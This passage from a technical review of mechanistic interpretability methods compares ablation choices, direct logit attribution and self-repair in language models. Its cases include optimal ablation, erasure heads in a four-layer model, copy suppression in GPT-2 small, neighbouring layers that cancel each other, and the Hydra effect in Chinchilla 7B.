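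They also scored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made circuit. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. A second hand-made circuit completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. For that circuit, the corresponding reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the other methods.

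Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since people who studied the mechanism closely presumably found the parts that matter. That is reasonable but not conclusive. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed their own completeness test, so it is a weak standard for judging a measure. An optimised constant could also make any circuit look better than it is by helping the remaining parts do a job they don't ordinarily do.

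Li and Janson acknowledge this second possibility but consider it unlikely for a complex task, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has backup heads for this task, and optimal ablation picks the constant that lets them compensate as well as they can. A low loss therefore shows that the rest of the network can perform well without the component's information, but not that the component contributed nothing in the ordinary run.

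### Results on factual recall

The second comparison concerns where a model retrieves a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-2-XL predicts "Paris". In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues (2022) add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), restore some components' original outputs, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

Adding noise ablates the subject's embeddings only partially, since the noisy embeddings still contain the original ones. Li and Janson instead replaced the embeddings with a trained constant, fitting it on 60% of their prompts and testing on the rest. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

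| Attention layers restored at the last position | Probability recovered, noise | Probability recovered, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Windows centred on layers 15–23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Most layers seem to help a little when the replacement is noise, but when it is the constant, a few help a lot and most do nothing. With the constant, layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone. The effects of single layers under noise are so small that Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at a time. The peaks are higher with the constant partly because it is trained to leave as little probability as possible unrecovered. That training doesn't explain the lower figures for the middle layers, so they are better evidence that the constant locates facts more precisely. Li and Janson leave open whether locating a fact more precisely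 helps with editing it.

They also point out that a common form of linear attribution is equivalent to a zero ablation. Researchers often multiply the residual stream after a middle layer by the unembedding to see what the model would predict so far. Doing this at the last position gives the same result as setting the writes of all later layers there to zero, so it has the same problems as other zero ablations.

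Li and Janson kept the later MLP layers running and replaced only the later attention layers' outputs with trained constants. In GPT-2-XL, the resulting predictions came within a loss of 0.01 of the model's own from about layer 35 on. The tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map to translate a middle layer's stream into a final one, didn't get that close even at the last layer. Much of what makes a middle layer's prediction look unfinished may be a missing constant, or a missing nonlinear step that needs no more information from other positions.

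### Findings that depend on the choice

In case studies of three published circuits, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that small changes in how one ablates can change a circuit's score a great deal. The value of the replacement is one of six choices that it identifies. The others are:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or neurons;
- whether to replace a component's write everywhere, on one connection or along a whole path;
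- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy the signal in a working run or restore it in a broken one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Of seven earlier studies that the paper compares, no two made the same six choices.

Whether an ablation replaces whole components or individual connections can matter as much as the replacement value. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of particular connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads working, whether or not it belongs to the proposed mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 75 circuits for a copying task, taken from five Pythia models. Keeping all of each selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's accuracy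 by up to 85 percentage points.

The replacement value itself can greatly affect the result, as in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which describes a way to train a model so that a small circuit is enough for a chosen task. In one task, the model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. During training and testing, every connection outside the circuit takes its value from a paired prompt with different argument names. The final circuits in three of the models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, score between 0.97 and 1.00 on this task.

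Senthil Kumar then tried mean ablation on circuits for the same task. A 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Guessing at random among the four argument names would score 0.25, so in the two circuits that scored 0.00, the averages seem to have pushed the model towards a wrong name rather than leaving it to guess.

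Circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a comparable fraction of connections was closed, so the special training doesn't explain this fragility. A small circuit leaves thousands of other connections that need replacement values, and the circuit runs with those values in place. Passing the test with paired prompts shows that the circuit carries the difference between the two prompts when the rest of the network is processing a nearly identical prompt. Senthil Kumar explicitly doesn't claim that the circuit would work with everything else set to zero.

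Other findings hold when the replacement value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, but much more when they were made of single MLP neurons. These results came from zero ablation, and they held when Li and Subramani reran the main tests using averages over altered prompts for the same task as the replacement values.

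| Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own (percentage points) | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, first selection method | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, second selection method | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, first selection method | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, second selection method | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The two selection methods use gradients in different ways to estimate which components matter. The contrast between coarse and fine circuits held under both. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Removing the circuits also still reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size and type, though in the two Llama models this gap shrank for neurons chosen by the second method, from about 0.49 of the original accuracy to 0.36 and 0.39.

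These results probably held in part because each compares one ablation with another of the same kind, so damage that a replacement does regardless of what it replaces largely cancels out. It wouldn't cancel out in a claim that a circuit alone recovers 90% of performance. How Li and Subramani selected the components mattered far more than the replacement value. The circuits that their two methods selected for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers, whereas the circuits that the first method selected for two different tasks shared 56%.

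### One best measure, or several questions

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the ablation is part of what defines the task, so it does not recommend one replacement. On this view, a circuit that is best under one method and poor under another hasn't been shown to be right or wrong. It says researchers should state precisely what they are claiming.

| Replacement | Question it can answer |
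|---|---|
| Zero | Does the network need this component to write anything at all? |
| Mean | Does it need the write to vary across the reference inputs? |
| Resample, random input | How much harm does unrelated information from this component do? |
| Paired prompt | Does the component carry the difference between these two prompts? |
| Optimal constant | How well can the rest of the network do with no information from it? |

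Li and Janson don't deny that the other questions exist, but they claim that people who talk about a component's "importance" nearly always mean the last one, and that the other methods answer it badly because they also count the harm done by false information. They also object on practical grounds to paired prompts, the strongest rival method. The two prompts must match token for token, which many behaviours don't allow. For example, changing "Paris is a city in the country of" to "Paris is not a city in the country of" shifts every token after "is" by one position, so most of the replacement values would come from the wrong token.

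If the question is how much a component's information helps the rest of the network, a method that always gives a lower loss without revealing more about the input is better. This is a good argument for a single best measure of that quantity, but Li and Janson concede that they have no exact definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is the correct one.

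Their measure would give the massive activations almost no importance because a constant can replace them without harm, even though the model fails without them. The measure also depends on the dataset. If the right answer were the same on every prompt, a constant could supply it, and a component that normally computes it would seem to contribute nothing. Finally, KL divergence from the model's own predictions can't be negative, so a name mover and a negative name mover can get the same score, although a logit difference would distinguish them.

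The extra work of running more than one replacement is small compared with the harm of misreading a single one. If zero ablation does far more damage than mean ablation, the network probably relies on the constant part of the component's output. If mean ablation does far more damage than replacement with the best constant, the mean itself is disrupting the later layers, and some of the measured effect comes from the replacement rather than the component.

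## A head whose output is deleted later: memory clean-up in a four-layer model

Even without any ablation, later components can erase what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream by writing the opposite vector. Direct logit attribution still counts the earlier component's full write, because it uses only that write and the output direction.

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small four-layer language model, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. The team called it clean-up behaviour in that paper and erasure in the published version (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

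### Finding the writer and the cleaners

To track how much of a write is left in the stream, Dao and colleagues define a projection ratio. For a write $w$ and any other vector $a$,

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, w) = \frac{a \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if $a$ is $w$ plus a vector orthogonal to $w$, 0 if $a$ is orthogonal to $w$, and −1 if $a$ is $-w$. The ratio of a sum is the sum of the ratios, so we can see which components add to a write and which remove it.

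The researchers searched the model for outputs that later disappear from the residual stream and found head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2). They ran 300 prompts from the training data and took the median ratio over all prompts and 1,024 token positions. The residual stream's ratio was about 0 before the head wrote, rose to about 1 afterwards, and stayed there to the end of layer 1. It was close to 0 again after the attention heads of layer 2.

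Six heads in layer 2, L2H2 to L2H7, delete about nine tenths of what L0H2 wrote. Each has a negative ratio, and their combined ratio has a median of −0.903.

These heads could have a negative ratio without responding to L0H2, if they write much the same vector every time and it happens to point the opposite way. To test this, Dao and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the value input of every layer-2 head and left it in place everywhere else, including those heads' queries and keys. The layer-2 heads attended where they had before but could no longer copy anything from L0H2. The clean-up then disappeared in the individual heads, and the stream's ratio stayed high after layer 2. So these heads read L0H2's output and write back its negative.

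### Why a model might write a vector and then delete it

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components manage the residual stream as a kind of memory. The stream has a fixed number of dimensions, which all components share. If only the early layers use a piece of information, deleting it afterwards frees its directions for other information.

A second possible reason is that the unembedding reads the whole final stream, so a vector left over from early processing would raise some tokens' logits and lower others', whether or not those tokens made sense. L0H2 resembles heads that record a token's position in the text, though its function isn't fully clear. Position can help determine where later heads attend, but it has little to do with whether the next word is "bottom" or "top".

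Neither reason has direct experimental support here. Dao and colleagues tested the removal, but left it to later work to study what the rest of the model does with the freed directions.

### Two large attributions that cancel

Suppose L0H2's write adds 10 to the logit of some token by direct logit attribution, and the cleaners write back −0.9 times that write. With the normalisation scale frozen, and ignoring any other use of the write, the numbers are:

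| Removed | Left in the logit | Change | Attribution of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – | – |
| Writer | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Cleaners | 10 | +9 | −9 |
| Both | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The attributions still add up to the right total, and the cleaners' attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing them. Only the writer's attribution is misleading, because it is ten times the effect of removing the writer. Without the writer, the cleaners have nothing to delete, so their −9 disappears too. As in the attention-only models, the gap comes from a second path, since the writer contributes 10 directly and −9 through the cleaners.

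Dao and colleagues looked for prompts on which this would mislead someone. They picked four tokens and, for each, wrote a prompt where the model ranked that token first and L0H2 had a sizeable attribution for it over the runner-up.

| Prompt | First choice | Second choice | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
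| A Python class definition ending in "def" | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2's attribution hardly changed when Dao and colleagues gave the head unrelated text of the same length, using 300 different texts for each prompt. The head was writing the same thing whatever the words were, so its attribution is weak evidence that it helps the model complete "Michigan State". The same swap greatly changed the attributions of the other heads that ranked highest on these prompts.

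The swap shows only that L0H2 doesn't use the words of the prompt. A head that always wrote the same vector could still raise the logit of "State" on every prompt, as a bias would, but the deletion in layer 2 stops L0H2 from doing so. The swap also suggests subtracting a head's average output at that position before taking the dot product, as a simple precaution. This is the right comparison for mean ablation anyway, and it would have left L0H2 with almost no attribution on these four prompts.

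Four hand-picked prompts can't show how often attribution misleads. For that, Dao and colleagues took 30 samples of training text, about 30,000 positions, and computed attributions for the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at each position. The writer's attribution and the cleaners' combined attribution had a correlation of only −0.159. The cleaners also do other work, which may swamp the clean-up, so Dao and colleagues isolated the part of the cleaners' output that comes from L0H2 through their value inputs:

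$$\sum_j A^{c}_{ij}\, W^{c}_{OV}\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is L0H2's write at position $j$, as normalised for layer 2, and $A^c$ and $W^c_{OV}$ belong to cleaner $c$. The attribution of this part had a correlation of −0.716 with the writer's. Complete removal would give a correlation of −1 and a slope of −1.

Because the first figure is low, someone who looked only at whole-head attributions would see a writer head with large values and six other heads with loosely related values, and would have little reason to link them.

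### Copy suppression: deleting a prediction

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the name-completion circuit, erases in a different way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, so the model predicts "war" instead. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the head, the model completed the phrase as "love and love".

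In gelu-4l, the clean-up heads copy the unwanted vector through their value inputs and reverse its sign. Head 10.7 instead receives the prediction through its query, which makes it attend to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token and copy that occurrence with a negative sign. Its suppression therefore depends on earlier layers through the attention pattern. If one froze the pattern and removed the heads that predicted "love", head 10.7 would still suppress "love" even though nothing was promoting it any more.

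McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights, using the output of the first MLP layer to represent each token.

- **What it writes:** for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers that token's own logit more than almost any other, placing it among the ten most suppressed. On web text, in cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.
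- **Where it attends:** if the query is a token's unembedding vector, meaning that the model is predicting the token, the best-matching key in the whole vocabulary is the same token in 95.7% of cases.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the second result might only mean that the head matches similar tokens. But the match was much weaker when the query used ordinary token representations instead of unembedding vectors, which is evidence against that explanation.

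To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they ablated everything in it except copy suppression. For each earlier token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit. They also replaced the output from every earlier token with its mean, except for the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They then compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

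$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%,$$

where $\overline D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's original predictions. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it draws on gave 95.2%. In the hundredth of cases where mean ablation did the most damage, the figure was 88.1%.

This is an unusually complete account of a head, since it covers general text and not just one task, but the percentage somewhat overstates how much it explains. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so the remaining 23.1% of the divergence corresponds to a logit change nearly half as large as the full one ($\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$). The test also keeps the head's actual attention weights on the retained tokens. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they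 can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses.

On the name-completion task, 10.7's negative attribution correctly describes its direct effect on the logits but makes the head look harmful, even though it lowers the model's loss on web text. McDougall and colleagues offer several speculative reasons why training would produce such a head. It may correct earlier heads that copy too readily. It may also curb overconfidence, since removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Or it may compensate for the shared embedding matrix, which could make the model tend to repeat the current token. But this can't be the only reason, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

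When the name movers are removed, the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the resulting self-repair to these heads.

### Whole layers that write against the stream

Erasure also shows up in the combined output of whole layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream's contents before the addition, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. A negative cosine means the layer partly cancels what is already there. A few early layers mostly reinforced the stream, and the rest of the first half tended to partly cancel it. From near the middle of the network onward, layers reinforced the stream again.

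The cosine is a coarse measure, as Csordás and colleagues note. If a layer deletes one thing and writes a new vector at right angles to the stream, only the deletion affects the dot product. The cosine also doesn't identify which component's earlier write is being cancelled.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layers with one another instead. For about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, they added each layer's attention output to its MLP output, then computed the cosine between the resulting vectors for every pair of layers. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart wrote roughly orthogonal or mildly aligned vectors. The effect was strongest in the first two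 thirds of each network.

Only the GPT-2 and Microsoft Phi families lacked this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the reason may be dropout after each attention and MLP block, which GPT-2 and Phi-3 share. This is a guess, since so few models lack the pattern. Many results about individual heads come from GPT-2 small, which therefore lacks a pattern common in newer models.

A cosine of −0.2 is well below what chance would produce. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, have a cosine with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so even the cutoff of −0.1 that Patrawala and colleagues use is more than six standard deviations below zero. But real writes aren't spread evenly over all directions. In the layers where the effect is strongest, 500 to 800 directions hold 80% of their variance. A fairer comparison pairs one layer's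 write on one token with the next layer's write on a different token. The cosines of these pairs had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean.

Both null models treat neighbouring layers as independent, but they can't be, because each layer reads a residual stream that contains the previous layer's output. The comparisons therefore rule out chance, but not a common cause that pushes the two layers in opposite directions.

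The architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern, which develops during training. Published checkpoints of OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training. It appeared in the middle layers at 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and then grew stronger and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it similarly, and all three models had it before any fine-tuning.

### Does the next layer respond to the previous one?

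Patrawala and colleagues tested for direct dependence by scaling one layer's write $a$ in the next layer's input to $(1+\alpha)a$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. As the write grew stronger, the next layer's output opposed it more, in a nearly linear relation. When $\alpha = -1$, which removes the write, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing write, most clearly in early layers. This resembles the repair other researchers see after ablating a layer, though it may have a separate cause.

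A cosine of −0.2 is compatible with two quite different kinds of response. If the two writes are equally long, the next layer could be shrinking the whole of $a$ by a fifth. Or it could be deleting outright a part that holds a fifth of $a$'s squared length, and leaving the rest alone. To distinguish these, Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives. A small change $\Delta$ in the layer's input changes its write by about $J\Delta$, so what reaches the stream after the layer is

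$$\Delta + J\Delta.$$

They took the eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much the layer adds back along that direction. A value of −1 means full deletion, 0 means no response, and a positive value means reinforcement. For each of 50 pairs of opposing writes, they looked at the 50 directions in which $a$ was largest. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 for these pairs, and around 0 for 50 pairs without opposition.

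This evidence favours selective deletion over uniform shrinking, but it has limits. The fifty directions held only a little over 15% of the variance of $a$. The approximation was accurate to about 5% when $a$ changed by less than a tenth, which is a much smaller change than removing $a$. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in an example matrix were negative, so such a layer opposes most small changes to its input. Part of its response to $a$ may therefore not be specific to $a$.

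Patrawala and colleagues propose that neighbouring layers oppose each other because one layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. They didn't test this directly, but some of their observations fit. In Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring layers opposed each other more often on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, than on words such as "sustainability". The number of opposing pairs also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

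Normalisation is another possible explanation, but it can't account for the whole effect. A layer reads a normalised stream, so its output can't depend on the stream's length and might be too large, leaving the next layer to correct the excess. But Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, OLMo 2 normalises the output instead of the input, and both still show the effect.

### Attribution in early and late layers

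If a layer deletes part of what the previous layer wrote, the two layers' direct logit attributions may partly cancel, as the writer's and cleaners' do in gelu-4l. Patrawala and colleagues' results don't show how much they cancel, because the measurements cover the whole residual stream and much of the opposition could lie in directions that barely affect the logits. The results do undermine the assumption that a vector found in one layer's output is still there at the end. Patrawala and colleagues suggest two effects of this deletion, though neither has been tested. It may be why some features extracted from a single layer seem irrelevant to the text, and why researchers who steer a model by adding a feature vector sometimes need to add so much of it.

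When a component writes near the output, fewer later components can delete what it wrote. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ranked heads by a form of direct logit attribution and found that, in several models, the top heads were mostly in late layers. They considered whether this was an artefact of the method, which ignores later components and so is a better approximation in late layers, but activation patching in two models also favoured upper layers.

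Gema and colleagues tested models on questions that had to be answered from the meaning of one sentence planted in a long text. They scored each head by how much more it wrote towards the answer from that sentence than from the rest of the text. In Qwen3-8B, mean-ablating the queries of the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers from 0.401 to 0. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the strongest earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model outputs, reduced the overlap to 0.292. When they kept the comparison between the planted sentence and the rest of the text but scored heads by attention weights alone, ablating the top 50 reduced it to 0.148.

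Removing heads that wrote strongly towards the answer, but mainly from other parts of the text, did no more harm than removing random heads. The ten heads with the highest attribution scores and the ten with the highest activation patching scores had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Even in late layers, attribution was better at finding a group of heads that mattered jointly than at ranking individual heads.

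## Chinchilla 7B: removing a layer and watching later layers respond

"The Hydra Effect", by McGrath and colleagues, compares direct logit attribution with the total effect of ablation for every layer of Chinchilla 7B, then traces the gap between them to particular later layers. Chinchilla 7B is a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind with 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

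### Two measures for every layer

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They come from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. The full dataset has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

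On each prompt, McGrath and colleagues took the logit of the token that the model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They measured each layer's importance for this number in two ways:

- **Direct logit attribution**, which the paper calls the direct effect.
- **Total effect**, from resample ablation at the last token position. The replacements were the same layer's writes on 15 other prompts from the dataset, and the effects were averaged.

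With 64 attention and MLP layers, this comes to about 1.2 million ablations. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's attribution close to zero. The two measures are comparable here because the replacement removes nearly everything that the attribution counts.

Freezing the normalisation scale, as attribution does, is also a reasonable approximation in most layers. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that replacing one component's output in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model changed the final scale only slightly, because the last layers contribute most of the residual stream's norm. They warn that the approximation may fail when zero-ablating components in those last layers.

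One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the attribution, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the answer and may also break later components that rely on its output. This happened in the numerical attention-only example, where the first head had an attribution of 2 but a total effect of 8.

In Chinchilla 7B, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's attribution for most layers and prompts. The early layers were an exception, with almost no attribution but large effects when ablated. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

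Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in the larger model on multiple-choice questions. They picked the 45 components with the highest attribution for the correct letter, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers. For each one, they inserted its output from a question with a different correct letter and measured how much that letter's logit rose. This total effect tracked attribution "only somewhat". The two components with the highest attribution had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't test this and had no satisfying explanation. One head in layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with a large total effect because later heads use its output to find the correct letter.

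### Adding up the later layers' responses

To find out where the difference arises, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's attribution in the ordinary run, ablated one layer, and computed the attributions again. The ablation can't affect earlier layers, and any change in a later layer's attribution is a response to it.

Suppose the ablation replaces the write $a^k$ of attention layer $k$ with $\tilde a^k$, and let $\tilde a^l$ and $\tilde m^l$ be the later layers' writes in the ablated run. The compensatory effect is the sum of the later changes:

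$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l>k} \left[\mathrm{DLA}(\tilde a^l) - \mathrm{DLA}(a^l)\right] + \sum_{l \ge k} \left[\mathrm{DLA}(\tilde m^l) - \mathrm{DLA}(m^l)\right].$$

The second sum starts at layer $k$ because each layer's MLP part comes after its attention part. If every attribution uses the original normalisation scale, the additive residual stream gives

$$\text{change in the logit} = \mathrm{DLA}(\tilde a^k) - \mathrm{DLA}(a^k) + \mathrm{CE}.$$

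For example, if a layer has an attribution of 2, its replacement has an attribution of 0, and the later layers' attributions rise by 1.4 in total, the logit falls by only 0.6. The formula leaves out any change in the final scale, which can also offset part of the loss.

### Which layers respond

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on an example prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. It resembles how the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond, but at the level of whole layers.

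The MLP layers responded differently. In the ordinary run, some late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top-ranked token. After the ablation they lowered it less, which is consistent with their having erased part of the attention layer's output in the ordinary run.

McGrath and colleagues described these examples as largely anecdotal, so they repeated the calculation for every layer and all 1,209 prompts. In the middle layers, the compensatory effect increased with the ablated layer's attribution. The relation was strongest at attention layer 23, where a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variance. The relation was weak for early layers, which have little attribution to replace, and for the last layers, which have few layers after them to respond.

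The 92% figure measures how predictable the response is, while the slope of the line measures how much of the lost logit the response restores. The slope was below 1 for every attention layer after layer 13, so on average the later layers didn't fully make up for the ablation. For the middle layers, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, so the 92% is not evidence that other attention layers take over from layer 23. Changes in attention layers made up more of the response when an earlier layer was ablated.

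Part of the correlation could arise because some prompts produce larger logits, which would make both the attribution and the response larger. The experiment also had no control like the shuffled perturbations Kousar and Zia used, so it doesn't show how much of the response depends on the missing content and how much would follow any disturbance of the same size.

The finding about MLP layers fits what Patrawala and colleagues saw in ordinary runs of other models. Attention layers tended to write in similar directions, while MLP layers tended to write against the attention and MLP layers just before them. But this opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each network, whereas McGrath and colleagues describe late MLP layers.

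It is also unclear what layer 20 replaces. It might restore only the push towards the answer, or it might also supply information that later layers would otherwise have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that telling these apart would require ablating several layers together.

### Erasure and repair can look the same

A pair of toy functions shows why the total effect can't reveal which kind of response has occurred. Let an early component write $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and let a later component write $f$, so that the output is

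$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

For erasure, $f = -x$. For repair, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. With $u = 5$, setting $x$ to zero has these results:

| | Erasure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ in the ordinary run | −5 | 0 |
| $f$ after the ablation | 0 | 5 |
| $y$ in the ordinary run | 0 | 5 |
| $y$ after the ablation | 0 | 5 |
| Total effect of the ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Compensatory effect | +5 | +5 |

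In both cases, the early component has an attribution of 5, a total effect of 0 and the same compensatory effect. But under erasure the output never depends on $x$, while under repair the whole answer comes from $x$ until $x$ is removed.

In the ordinary run, the later component's attribution is −5 under erasure and 0 under repair, so McGrath and colleagues needed the attributions from before the ablation, as well as the changes, to tell the two apart. A second ablation would also distinguish them, because removing $f$ alone raises the output from 0 to 5 under erasure and changes nothing under repair.

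The repair function acts like a switch, but a component that responds in proportion to what is missing, with $f = u - x$, would give the same results in the table. Halving $x$ would distinguish them, because the output would be 7.5 with the switch and 5 with the proportional response. Complete deletion measures the response at only one point, so Ahmad and colleagues vary how much they remove.

McGrath and colleagues also ask whether credit for an answer belongs to the layer that acted in the ordinary run or to the layers that would have compensated and produced the same answer if that layer were ablated. They suggest that the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, may help.

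### Repair without dropout

Chinchilla 7B compensates for a removed layer even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the reason GPT-2 small has backup heads. DeepMind also didn't use stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random during training. A model can therefore learn to compensate for missing components without having had any deliberately switched off during training.

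This rules out dropout as a general requirement for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small. One could test that by training two models that differ only in whether they use dropout.

It is harder to explain why a model trained without dropout would use parameters to survive damage that never happens in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might sometimes break a component, so a network with backups would learn better. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

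Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer that many layers refine. If one component doesn't do a job, the signal that the job needs doing is still in the stream, and a later component can respond to it even if no component exists as a spare.

Some evidence from GPT-2 small supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. But the researchers also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis probably doesn't describe every component.

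### What this means for automated searches

McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies. A search that ranks components by total effect will underrate those that later layers compensate for. If a layer has an attribution of 2 and later layers compensate for 70% of it when the layer is removed, its total effect is 0.6, so it ranks below a layer with an attribution of 1 and no compensation. Once the search removes a component, it also takes its next measurements on a network that has already adapted to the removal.

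Such a search can still work when repair is incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that it only needs to identify which components belong in the circuit, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A component 100 times as important as a typical one would still stand out after losing 70% of its measured effect. The search is more likely to miss components near the cutoff, and components such as the name movers, which work on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

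Ranking by attribution instead would miss components that act only through later ones. Compensation can also mislead fast approximations to ablation, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found in *AtP* (2024). A single prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to ablate one by one. Attribution patching instead estimates all their total effects at once from gradients:

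$$\text{estimated effect} = (\tilde c - c) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial c},$$

where $c$ is a component's activation, $\tilde c$ its replacement and $Y$ the output being measured. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true total. The search may then discard the component without ever ablating it.

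To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results. At least some of these estimates block the layer responsible for the cancellation. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, this recovered three neurons whose effects the simpler method had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation having hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation also hid it, the cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

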